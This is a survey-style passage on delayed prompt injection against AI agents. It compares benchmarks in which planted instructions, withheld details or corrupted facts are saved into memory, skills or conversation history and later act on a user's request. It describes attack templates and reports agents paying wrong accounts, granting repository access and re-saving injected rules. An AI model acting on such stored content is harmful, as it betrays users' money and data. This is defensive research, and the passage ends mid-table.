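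Most users would not have noticed a stored instruction at work. Li and colleagues also checked whether the agent did everything the user had asked for. Under attack, it did so in 77.9% of the stored-instruction runs and 73.7% of the missing-information runs, including direct runs and runs in which the attack failed. The figure for corrupted facts is 29.1%, but a successful attack of that kind usually spoils the user's task, for example by making the agent pay the wrong account.

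### Does the direct test pick out the safer models?

The direct test for stored instructions could mislead a buyer choosing between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for an agent that keeps editable skills. Gemini fails the direct test in 6.2% of cases and DeepSeek in 17.9%, but with editable skills, the attack succeeds in 92.6% of cases for Gemini and 57.4% for DeepSeek.

This reversal depends on where the instructions are stored. Averaged over all three places, DeepSeek-R1 is again the more vulnerable model, with 51.0% against 42.4%. The three models with the highest direct rates for stored instructions also have the three highest later rates, in the same order. The direct test therefore gives some indication of which models are at risk, but a buyer can't use it to predict what will happen with a particular kind of storage.

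With corrupted facts, the models' ranking changes between the direct and later rates, even in the averages. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest direct rate of the seven models, 32.0%, but only the fifth-highest later rate. Qwen3.5-Plus has a direct rate of 2.7% but a later rate of 59.6%, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's.

The models with low direct rates differ so little on the direct tests that a different order later is hardly a reversal. On the direct test for stored instructions, the difference between 3.1% and 3.7% is one case out of 162. Four of the seven models are within one case of each other on that test, but their later averages range from 6.4% to 24.3%. With corrupted facts, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Flash each failed one direct case out of 150.

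Qwen3.5-Flash has the lowest later average for all three strategies. It completed the user's requests in 66.0% of all its runs, the best result of the seven, so it isn't a generally broken agent. But it also saved the attacker's content less often than Qwen3.5-Plus, and the benchmark doesn't show whether it was being careful or just used its storage less. Results for four sizes of the older open model Qwen3 suggest the second explanation. The later rate for stored instructions rises from 9.3% for the smallest model to 24.7% for the largest, and Li and colleagues suspect that being bad at using memory and skills partly protects the small models.

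### Where the later attack does no better

Seven models, three strategies and three storage locations give 63 comparisons with the direct baseline. The later attack has a higher success rate than the baseline in 57, the same rate in three and a lower rate in three.

GPT-5.4 is an exception. It carried out 6 of the 162 direct instructions (3.7%) but none of the instructions left in the conversation history, whether complete or missing details. When the history contained corrupted facts, however, the attack succeeded in 77 of 150 cases (51.3%), compared with 1 of 150 (0.7%) on the direct test.

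GPT-5.4 does not follow old instructions in conversation history, but it relies on old facts there. It did follow about 35% of the instructions stored in memory or skills. A developer who tested it only with instructions stored in conversation history would have concluded that delay makes attacks harmless.

The other two exceptions are Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5-Flash with instructions stored in skills. They involve five and two cases respectively, too few to support a conclusion.

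### When the second request comes in a new session

Li and colleagues tested new sessions only in a follow-up, with the two Qwen3.5 models. If the agent had saved the attacker's content but the attack had then failed, they tried again in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus with stored instructions in memory, 41.0% of the saved attacks had worked in the original session, and another 44.6% worked in the new one.

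The total, 85.6%, isn't comparable with the direct baseline, because it counts only attacks that the agent had saved and gives each of them two chances. The follow-up also didn't replay attacks that had already succeeded, so it doesn't give an ordinary success rate for a new session. It does show that the risk remains after the conversation ends, and that an agent can pass the main test while its memory still contains a working attack.

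Other benchmarks test the attack in a new session. Xie and colleagues wrote 486 cases that end the first session, discard the conversation and keep only the agent's working environment, including its files and memory. Their 14 tools actually run, whereas an LLM imitates the tools in Li and colleagues' benchmark. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) runs a similar test on Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses that people use for real work. It tests the attack at the start of a new session and again after up to five harmless interactions. In several settings, the success rate was still high after five.

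Neither design by itself isolates the effect of delay, which requires changing only the attack's timing. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) comes closer to this than Li and colleagues do. It uses matched pairs of attacks with the same harmful goal, document and environment. One version of the injected text tells the agent to act at once, and the other tells it to wait for something the user says later. Success requires a real tool call that changes something. This is a cleaner comparison for stored instructions, but it has no equivalent for corrupted facts, which contain no command to postpone.

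### Newer models

Li and colleagues' comparison covers models from spring 2026 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic launched on 7 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. They ran it in Claude Code on mock web pages that compare sellers. On some pages, a seller's picture contained a written request that the agent remember to favour that seller, who had the lowest score. They then asked for a ranking in a new session, which carried over only the agent's own memory.

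Haiku 5.5 put the attacker's choice first in 40.0% of all runs with the doctored picture, in 42.5% when the page gave the same message as ordinary text, and in 2.5% with a clean picture. This test needs the clean picture for comparison because an agent can rank sellers badly by mistake, but is unlikely to email an attacker's address by accident.

The 40% rate is in the same range as Li and colleagues' averages, and like theirs it counts every run. But a biased ranking is a milder harm than a stolen balance, and a model may be more likely to comply with it. The test also has no version in which the picture contains an instruction to bias the ranking immediately. It shows that Haiku 5.5 is vulnerable to a stored attack, but not whether it is more vulnerable to a stored attack than to a direct one.

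Developers' own reports can leave out the later request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a demanding test by the security company Gray Swan, whose attacking agent, Shade, was trained on a wide range of real attack techniques. Shade attacks the model partway through 85 recorded tasks for coding agents and personal assistants. Each attack has a goal that the agent can achieve in one assistant turn, so an agent that saved injected content for a later request could still get a perfect score.

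## At which step does a stored attack succeed or fail?

Injected content has to get through three steps to do harm by way of an agent's memory or skills. The agent has to save it, retrieve it while serving a later request, and act on it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the product of the rates for these steps:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

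The bar means "given that", so the last rate covers only the runs in which the agent saved the content and retrieved it. In the Hallam case, the steps are noting the false account number on Monday, looking it up on Thursday, and paying into that account.

Two agents can have the same ASR for different reasons. Suppose one agent saves 90% of attacks and acts on a third of those, while another saves 30% and acts on all of them. Both have an ASR of 30%, but after 100 attempts the first agent also has 60 unused attacks in its memory.

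### Writes and harm in the sleeper-attack benchmark

Li and colleagues counted how often the agents called the tool that updates their memory or skills, and how often the attack then succeeded. The table combines the results for all seven models. The third column of figures is calculated from their counts.

| Attack and place | Runs with a write (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Success among runs with a write (%) | Write but no success (%) |
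|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction, memory | 84.1 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 51.8 |
| Stored instruction, skills | 81.3 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Missing information, memory | 72.6 | 31.5 | 42.5 | 41.7 |
| Missing information, skills | 73.6 | 39.0 | 52.9 | 34.7 |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 70.3 | 40.7 | 57.9 | 29.6 |
| Corrupted fact, skills | 65.6 | 58.8 | 89.6 | 6.9 |

In the 2,100 corrupted-fact runs with memory or skills, the agent made a write in 1,427 (68.0%), and 1,044 of those writes ended in harm (73.2%). Multiplying the two rates gives the overall ASR, 49.7%.

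Agents saved instructions more often than corrupted facts but acted on them less often. This makes sense because only a saved instruction requires the agent to do something nobody asked for. When agents had memory, they wrote to it in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. In 51.8% of runs, the agent wrote to memory but the attack had not succeeded by the end of the test.

Missing-information attacks add a step, because the agent also has to get the missing details from the user. Across conversation history, memory and skills, the agents got every detail they needed in 50.9% of runs, and 62.4% of those runs ended in harm.

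The breakdown also helps explain why Qwen3.5-Flash had such a low ASR. With stored instructions in memory, Flash made a write in 43.8% of runs, and 8.5% of those attacks worked in the same session. The figures for Qwen3.5-Plus are 85.8% and 41.0%. Flash wrote about half as often as Plus but, after a write, carried out the attack only about a fifth as often, so its lower use of memory explains the smaller part of the gap.

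These figures cover two steps rather than three because Li and colleagues didn't measure retrieval separately. The formula also assumes that the attack can reach the later request only through what the agent saved. But in their main test, the injected text is usually still in the conversation. This seems to have mattered occasionally, since seven of the 357 successful missing-information attacks in the memory setting came from runs with no recorded write.

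### What counts as a write

Li and colleagues' write rate counts calls to the update tool, regardless of what the agent saved. The agents had instructions to save useful information for later, so some of those calls may have stored something harmless. The share of runs that left a working attack in memory could therefore be lower than 51.8%.

*MemSecBench* (2026) has a stricter test. It compares the contents of memory before and after the session and counts a write as successful only if the target content appears in a new or changed entry. The tool's report of success isn't enough. If the write fails this test, the benchmark skips the later stages and doesn't credit the agent with resisting them.

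Even researchers who inspect the contents disagree about what counts as a stored attack. Wang and colleagues require the saved text to preserve the attacker's whole rule, including what triggers it and where it applies, though the wording may change. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also accept a fragment that keeps only part of the meaning in *MemoryDojo*. If the firm's agent noted that Hallam had changed banks but left out the new account number, Yang and colleagues would probably count the attack as stored, and Wang and colleagues would not.

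The rule for counting a write as successful affects which step looks weak. A loose rule that counts partly stored instructions raises the write rate and lowers the rate for the next step, because an agent can't carry out an instruction it never fully stored. The overall attack success rate (ASR) stays the same.

A write may still be harmful even if the attack doesn't succeed. In the stored-instruction cases where the attacker wanted private data, the agent completed an action with the sending or sharing tool in 50.9% of runs with memory, but only 28.8% of runs met the full rule for success. In some of the other runs, the agent may have sent the wrong data, or sent the right data after skipping a step the rule requires.

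### Saved attacks that work later

In 139 of Li and colleagues' 162 cases, the attack's instructions were stored in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory. The first trigger succeeded in 41.0% of those 139 cases and failed in the other 82. In a follow-up, a second trigger in a new session succeeded in 62 of those 82, which raised the combined success rate to 85.6% of the 139 cases, or 73.5% of all 162.

Trying again may explain part of the rise, but 62 of the 82 cases succeeded on the second request, compared with about 34 if it had had the same 41.0% chance as the first. These cases had already failed once, so they were probably harder than average. Li and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so an exact repeat would often have failed again.

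The new session therefore seems to have helped the attack. Perhaps the original session still contained the web page or email that the note came from, which made the note look suspicious. In a new session, the agent sees only its own note. Testing this would require repeating the failed cases in the original session as well, which Li and colleagues did not do.

The gain from a second trigger varied by attack type and model. With instructions stored in skills, the second trigger made only 2 of 107 previously failed attacks succeed on Qwen3.5-Plus. With corrupted facts in memory, it made 41 of 48 succeed on Qwen3.5-Plus and 29 of 71 on Qwen3.5-Flash.

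### Why some agents rarely save the attack

Researchers disagree most about the first step. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. These agents keep lasting instructions and notes in ordinary text files. In early trials, the researchers found it difficult to make the agents overwrite these files by showing them outside content. They suspect the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. They give no success rate for these attempts, and in the main experiments they put the attacks directly into the files, which sets $P(\text{write})$ to 1.

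The results in *Hidden in Memory* are almost the opposite, even for GPT-5.5, which both teams tested. Pulipaka and colleagues gave six models documents containing an attack and checked whether each model saved a false memory about the user. A simple attack put the false memory in a made-up user review at the end of the document. For a stronger one, an LLM revised the wording over many rounds while another LLM criticised the failed attempts.

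The table gives results for false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files. The models saved memories with their own memory tool. The last two columns cover later requests on a related topic.

| Model | Saved, simple attack (%) | Saved, stronger attack (%) | Retrieved (%) | Acted on, once retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
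| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 59.5 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.5 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

GPT-5.5 saved 2.5% of the false memories under the simple attack and 91.5% under the stronger one. If Gadgil and colleagues' early attempts were closer to the simple attack, the two studies' results for the model may be largely consistent.

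The kind of memory also matters. The assistants in *Hidden in Memory* have a tool meant for recording facts about the user, while the files in *Bad Memory* contain standing instructions that a user often writes by hand. When Pulipaka and colleagues put GPT-5.5 into set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, it saved the false memories less often.

Claude Code also has its own memory, separate from the files that Gadgil and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues' doctored picture affected Claude Haiku 5.5's rankings in a new session through that memory. So an outsider may be able to get an attack into one of Claude Code's stores even if the other is hard to change.

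Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few of the false memories in the table. Pulipaka and colleagues think its safety training may be responsible, because it refused openly more often than the other models and stayed fairly resistant in more permissive set-ups. But its resistance depends on the subject, and it saved 64.2% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs or about how the assistant should behave in conversation.

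Sonnet 4.6 was also much less resistant at the last step. Pulipaka and colleagues tested all the models on a common set of false memories, whether or not a given model would have saved them, and Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of those it retrieved. It is fairly safe overall in this benchmark because it rarely saves the attack, but that would not help if the false memory came from another model or a shared file.

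Multiplying the rates in a row gives only a rough estimate of the combined rate, because Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps on different samples. The product for GPT-5.4 is 79%, while the combined rates they report for these attacks range from 3.0% to 66.0%.

### Getting the attack back out of memory

Li and colleagues made retrieval easy by instructing their agents to review everything in memory at the start of each request, and to look there again if the user mentioned a saved value. An agent that followed these instructions would almost always find the attacker's note, so most attacks that failed after the note was stored probably failed at the last step.

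In the main retrieval test in *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model chose which memories to show the assistant. It retrieved at least 94% of the false memories about agent actions when the later request was on a related topic, but only 13% to 18% when the request was unrelated. The combined success rate for unrelated requests was at most 5%. Some assistants put every saved memory into every conversation, which removes this obstacle for the attacker.

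*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading memory in the MPBench benchmark. The agents OpenClaw and HERMES both ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B, using 3,240 test cases.

Their measures have misleading names. They use ASR for the write rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in memory. Their retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of successfully written cases in which the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflects the stored instruction, so it combines retrieval and use. Yang and colleagues use RSR for the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns any of the attacker's content, whether or not the agent acts on it.

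In MPBench, OpenClaw had a write rate of 34.25% and an RSR of 17.40%, while HERMES had 66.67% and 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging suggests that about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of attacks on HERMES succeed from start to finish. Averaged over both agents, the write rate was 50.46% and the RSR 41.05%. Multiplying these averages gives about 21%, which is far from the estimate for either agent.

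Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes to and reads from its memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory more often, which gives an attack more chances to get in. It loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw is more selective about what it saves, and it sees a saved entry only if it decides to search its memory. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the harnesses, but these differ in many ways and the experiment doesn't isolate any one of them.

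Even within OpenClaw, the step where an attack most often fails depends on the type of attack. Plain commands to remember something got into memory in 18.25% of cases, and 44.23% of the stored commands affected a later session. Commands triggered by a common user reply, such as "yes", got into memory in 67.89% of cases, but only 13.79% of them had an effect later. Overall, about 8% of the plain commands and 9% of the triggered ones affected a later session.

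Write rates in some real uses may be higher than those measured in MPBench. In the benchmark's email, Slack and web cases, the agent received the attacker's text in a block labelled as outside data, with an instruction not to trust it. A deployed agent would normally find this text in a tool's output and might not be warned about it.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how readily each agent writes to and reads from memory. Li and colleagues told their agents to do both, so writes were common and attacks mostly failed at the point of use. HERMES does both by design. OpenClaw does both less often, and few attacks on it succeed at every step. Claude Code and Codex protect their instruction files from outside content but load the main ones automatically, so the model sees an attack that gets into those files at the start of every session.

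### Acting on what is already there

Gadgil and colleagues' main experiment starts with the attack already stored. They planted three kinds of attack in the workspace files, then gave the agent an ordinary task. The first attack was meant to make the agent add code to new files that prints the user's private key, the second to make it install a software package with known security holes, and the third to make it recommend a particular credit card. The table shows the share of ten trials in which each attack worked.

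| Model | Print private key (%) | Install unsafe package (%) | Recommend the card (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The stronger model from each company never printed the key but usually installed the package. A demand to expose a private key is plainly suspicious, while a request for a particular package version looks like routine project setup. However, the researchers put each attack in a different file, and only the file with the key attack loads automatically. The columns therefore differ in how the agent reached the attack as well as in the action requested.

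Ten trials is also a small sample. An attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail in all ten trials in about one in 18 experiments. Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 80% of these trials, but in only 60% when Gadgil and colleagues repeated the test as the first part of a longer experiment.

An agent that refuses to act on a stored attack may still leave it in place. In that longer experiment, each agent did the task that could trigger the attack, then an unrelated one, then a second task that could trigger it. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the planted rule was still in the file at the end of every trial. In the credit card case, it told the user that the rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but usually left it in place while waiting for an answer. If the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the same file. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 more often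 deleted the rule about the key, and in some trials wrote their own rule against exposing secrets.

### When the agent saves the attack again

The attack failed in that session because GPT-5.2 did not install the unsafe package, but the model had not recognised the attack. It told the user to install the package. It also copied the instruction from a notes file, which the agent reads only if it chooses to, into the main instruction file, so the instruction would load automatically in the next session.

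The private-key attack on Haiku 4.5 similarly became more successful, rising from 60% on the first task to 100% on the last. By then, the project often contained a file with the key-printing code, which Haiku had written itself, so the attack was in the project's code as well as in the instruction file. Gadgil and colleagues think the file made Haiku less suspicious. Wang and colleagues warn that files other than memory may also carry over between sessions in their own tests, so they don't attribute all the later harm to memory.

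The three-step formula covers only one write and one later request, so it leaves out this kind of spread. Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark to track the spread. They combine AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, add the attack to one tool output, and let the agent continue. An automatic memory system records each session and supplies relevant entries to the next. When the attacker's content reappears, they record whether it came from the original entry or one the system wrote later.

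All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, but later behaviour changed much more in some than in others. Each system has two reported success rates. The first is the share of sequences in which the attack works at least once after the session where it was planted. The second is the share of all later tasks on which it works. Under the first rate, the Hallam case counts as one success whether the firm pays the attacker one invoice and then corrects the account number or pays the attacker every invoice for a year.

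## How does the place of storage change the result?

The false account number in the Hallam case can reach the later payment because the web page is still in the conversation, because the agent noted the number in its memory, or because it added the number to its written procedure for paying suppliers. Earlier tests mostly covered one kind of store at a time. *AgentPoison* (2024) showed that planted entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base can steer what it does later, though Xie and colleagues point out that its attacker can write to the store directly. *MINJA* (2025) got attacks into memory through ordinary queries instead, and *Skill-Inject* (2026) studies malicious skill files. Li and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack through conversation history, memory and skills, so their results can be compared across the three.

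### How content gets in and out

Conversation history carries injected content forward without the agent deciding to keep it. The model sees the attacker's exact words and can see that they came from a tool. The text can disappear before the session ends if the harness cuts old messages.

With memory, the agent must save a note and fetch it later, but Li and colleagues made the fetching nearly automatic by telling their agents to reread everything.

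Skills in this benchmark are reference documents. There are 21 general skills, each for a category of tools, and 309 specific ones, each for a single tool. Before using a tool, the agent is supposed to read the general skill for its category and then the specific one. The attacker's instruction goes into the general skill, so the agent can encounter it again when using any tool in the category.

In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus had saved an attacker's note in its skill for location services. When the user later asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name, gave that collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops. When the same attack was in the conversation history, or told the agent to act immediately, the model never touched the repository's list of collaborators.

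### The averages for each store

The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven models, in percent.

| Attack | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Missing information | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| Corrupted fact | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

On average, both kinds of planted instruction work best in skills, and corrupted facts work best in conversation history. A plausible reason is that a false account number on a web page looks like any other data a tool returns, and it stays in the conversation without the agent having to save it. An instruction looks out of place on a web page but not in a skill, which is a document meant to tell the agent what to do.

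Qwen3.5-Flash is an extreme case. When the attacks were placed in conversation history, 80.0% of the corrupted facts succeeded, but only 13.0% of the stored instructions and none of the missing-information attacks did. In one direct test involving an online shop, the model requested confirmation before deleting a product. When the false product number was already in the conversation and the user later asked to remove a saved, discontinued product, the model deleted the wrong one.

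A benchmark with only one store would rank the three attacks in the same order on average, but the size of the gaps between them would depend heavily on which store it used. Corrupted facts beat stored instructions by 42 percentage points in conversation history, 20 in skills and 8 in memory.

The place of storage can change which type of attack works better on the same model. GPT-5.4 ignored stored instructions in conversation history but relied on corrupted facts there. In memory, stored instructions succeeded in 35.2% of cases and corrupted facts in 14.0%, so a test of memory alone would suggest that the model is more vulnerable to stored instructions.

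### How far the averages hold for individual models

This table breaks down two of the three attacks by model, again in percent.

| Model | Instruction, history | Instruction, memory | Instruction, skills | Fact, history | Fact, memory | Fact, skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 82.7 | 68.0 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.3 | 25.3 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 36.7 | 100.0 |
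| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.0 | 35.2 | 24.7 | 62.7 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 14.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 13.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 11.3 |

Instructions stored in skills have the highest average, but skills are the worst place for only one of the seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without that model, the average is about 34% for memory and about 30% for both skills and conversation history.

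The result for corrupted facts also depends on one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. Without it, conversation history and skills both average about 67%. Conversation history is the worst place for only Qwen3.5-Flash and Llama 3.3, while skills are worst for four of the others.

Two of the differences are more robust. Corrupted-fact attacks succeed less often in memory than in skills or conversation history, with or without Qwen3.5-Flash. Agents wrote to memory about as often as to skills, so most of the gap between those two must arise after the write. Missing-information attacks still work best in skills when Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out, averaging about 33%, compared with 25% for memory and 23% for conversation history.

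Much of the variation between models probably comes from how readily they use memory and skills, which small models often fail to use. A developer therefore can't choose the safest store from the averages and has to test the model and the store together.

### The wording changes along with the store

Li and colleagues wrote a separate template for each combination of attack and store, so the wording of an attack changes when its location does. They refined the templates on a single model, MiniMax-M2, using at most five cases and three rounds for each combination, and then applied them unchanged to all models. They acknowledge that further searching could give different results. If one template happened to be more effective than another, the store it was written for would look more dangerous than it is.

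For stored instructions, conversation history and skills can be compared fairly cleanly because the note is almost the same in both. It presents the harmful task as one left unfinished earlier in the session. The version for skills adds only a request to save the note.

The missing-information attack differs more between memory and skills. In memory, the note describes a pending request that still needs some details from the user. In skills, it describes a safety check, with an instruction to treat the skill as locked until the user supplies those details. This more forceful wording could account for some of the difference between 31.5% and 39.0%.

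The wording may also explain why, with Qwen3.5-Plus, a second attempt in a new session succeeded for most of the failed instructions stored in memory but almost none of those stored in skills. The note in the skills is limited to the current session, so an agent that reads it in a new session has good reason to think it has expired, while the template for memory refers only to a later interaction. The second attempt therefore doesn't show that skills are safer than memory once a session ends.

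The user's later request also affects the result, at least for conversation history. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the planted instruction the same but added an innocent detail to the later request. On Qwen3.5-Plus, the attack succeeded in 12.0% of cases with the ordinary request, 88.0% when the user mentioned a deadline, and 86.0% when the user mentioned feeling stressed. Qwen3.5-Flash showed almost the same pattern.

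Each of these rates comes from only 50 cases, but the increases are far too large to be due to chance. They make it hard to call conversation history the safest place for a stored instruction, although it has the lowest average. The researchers didn't try the same details with memory or skills, so those rates might rise too.

### When more requests come in between

A longer test put harmless requests between the planting and the trigger. It used only Qwen3.5-Plus and only corrupted facts. The table compares the results at the shortest and longest distances between planting and trigger.

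| Store | Shortest distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 62.7% (94 of 150) | 40.7% (61 of 150) |
| Memory | 49.3% (74 of 150) | 42.7% (61 of 143) |
| Skills | 68.5% (100 of 146) | 63.1% (94 of 149) |

The paper is inconsistent about the shortest distance. The appendix labels that column interaction 1, but that is when the attacker plants the false fact, so no later request could have triggered it. The main text describes the shortest distance as a trigger in interaction 2.

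The counts support the main text. The rates for conversation history and memory are the same as in the main test. Skills also have the same 100 successes, but their rate is 68.5% here rather than 66.7%, only because Li and colleagues left four runs out of the total. The columns in the appendix may show requests since the planting, in which case the last one, labelled 20, would refer to the twenty-first interaction rather than the twentieth, but this wouldn't affect the conclusion.

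Attacks stored in conversation history succeed a third less often over this distance. The drops for memory and skills are small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. Li and colleagues attribute the drop for conversation history to dilution, as the false value becomes one item among many as the conversation grows. An agent that rereads its memory at every request, and the relevant skill before using a tool, reads the false value again each time.

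For this model, the gap between skills and conversation history is 6 points at the shortest distance and 22 at the longest, so a test at only the shortest distance would make conversation history look nearly as dangerous as skills. A new session would widen the gap further, since it removes the conversation but leaves the skills in place. The experiment doesn't cover stored instructions, which might fade at a different rate because they compete with the user's newer requests.

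### Stores that load automatically

Xie and colleagues, who test attacks only across sessions, distinguish three places where an attack can survive: the agent's memory, its files, and the data held by connected tools and applications. They also distinguish three ways it can return. The harness may load a store at the start of every session, the agent may search the store, or the content may come back only when the agent opens a file or calls a tool.

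The study tested five models with three stores on shopping, travel and finance tasks, and repeated each case three times. On average, the attack succeeded in 41.9% of runs. False facts succeeded in 73.6%, attempts to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in 6.8%. The higher success rate of false facts is therefore not limited to Li and colleagues' simulated tools or to attacks that remain in the conversation.

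Once the attacker's content was in a store that loads automatically, it always reached the model in the later session, compared with only about half the time for stores that the agent has to search. Across all the stores, 79.4% of failures to bring back saved content happened because the agent never ran a search.

If the firm's agent keeps supplier details in a file that loads at the start of every session, the false account number will always be in its context on Thursday. If it keeps them in a searchable memory, the attack also depends on whether the agent searches for them. This fits the difference between HERMES, which loads its memory into every session, and OpenClaw, which has to search its memory.

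Xie and colleagues don't give a final success rate for each store, so their results don't show how much more often an attack does harm when the store loads automatically. A doubling is a reasonable guess only if the model is equally likely to act on the content in both cases. It might be more likely to act on a note it had searched for.

The result suggests that Li and colleagues' success rates for memory would be lower for an agent that must decide for itself when to search.

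### When the harness does the storing

Memory systems also differ in the form in which they store information. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares three memory designs using 1,227 cases and ten models. Its harness saves every record, including the attacker's, and then shows the model the three records that share the most words with the current request. The model never decides whether to save or look up a record, so the test covers only what happens after an attack has been stored.

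The three designs would treat the notice on Hallam's page differently:

- **Text chunks.** The system stores the whole notice as one record, in its original wording.
- **Separate facts.** The system splits the notice into sentences and stores each as its own record. A search might then return the sentence about a change of bank but not the one with the account number.
- **Notes and summaries.** The system keeps the original text, adds a shorter note, and writes a summary of the whole episode.

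Gao and colleagues measured how often the model's answer matched the attacker's target rather than the correct answer. The average was 67.9% for text stored as chunks, 63.1% for notes and summaries, and 56.6% for separate facts. They think that splitting the text dilutes the attack and that summaries weaken it somewhat.

The three designs rank in this order for all ten models, whereas the worst store varies among the seven models in Li and colleagues' study. The order is probably consistent here because the harness does all the storing and searching, so the models differ only in what they do with the text. A model that often fails to check its memory would be no safer here, because the harness supplies the records anyway.

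These rates are not comparable with attack success rates from other benchmarks, because every attack gets into the store, a step at which many attacks fail elsewhere. The model also only has to give a short written answer, rather than complete a payment or send an email.

Gao and colleagues also varied the structure of the attack. The simplest kind puts the harmful content into a single record, such as a note that Hallam's account number has changed, and succeeded in 45.4% of runs. Another kind, which succeeded in 51.7%, spreads the content over several records that look harmless on their own. One record might mention that Hallam has a second account, another might say that payments to it arrive faster, and a third might give its number. The most successful kind, at 76.7%, uses a record that stays inactive until a particular situation arises, such as the year-end accounts.

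Attacks spread over several records often fail because the search doesn't return all the pieces. Their success rate rises steeply when the harness shows the model more records. In a separate analysis of runs where the search returned everything the attack needed, these attacks succeeded 86.2% of the time, compared with 37.4% for single records and 53.9% for inactive ones. A system that loads its whole memory wouldn't have this obstacle, so it could be especially exposed to these attacks.

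The main test uses small stores, but an agent in daily use might accumulate hundreds of records. Gao and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 with two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, which automatically select what to extract and save. Increasing the number of background records from 50 to 500 lowered the attacker's success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but it was still between 39% and 44%. The models' accuracy without an attack also fell by 1 to 8 points, probably because useful records had become harder to find too.

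The search method had an even larger effect. Two versions of Mem0 differed only in how they searched. One compared records with the request by meaning alone, and the other also matched words. With 500 records, the attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when the system searched by meaning alone and roughly 40% of the time when it used both methods. This difference is larger than the 11 points between the best and worst of the three storage designs. Searching by meaning alone also gave more correct answers without an attack, so the extra safety didn't make the system less useful.

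## What changes when the attacker can try again or the conversation runs longer?

Most of the tests so far give the attacker one chance per case, but real attackers can often try again. In the Hallam case, the attacker can rewrite the doctored page after every failure and wait for the agent's next visit. Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from the failures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100.

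The formula assumes that every test case is equally hard. Benchmarks mix easy and hard cases, so the attack success rate (ASR) rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. If an attack always works on one case in a hundred and never on the others, the ASR is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. For a given average chance per attempt, the formula therefore gives the highest ASR that repetition alone can produce. An ASR well above that value suggests that later attempts were better than the first. An ASR below it doesn't rule out learning, because an attacker may improve and still fail on the hard cases.

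### Fifteen rounds against an agent that starts afresh

Jain and colleagues give an attacking LLM up to 15 rounds against an agent that keeps no memory of earlier rounds. In each of their 21 scenarios, the defending model has a job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what it reads. Eleven scenarios test indirect injection. In several of the others, the attacker directly asks for something, such as confidential data, so the overall ASR doesn't measure injected content alone. The models have no tools, and a program checks only the text they write.

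Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle ends when the attacker first succeeds or after 15 rounds. The table shows the share of battles that each defender had lost by a given round.

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Battles lost, of 945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
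| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3 |
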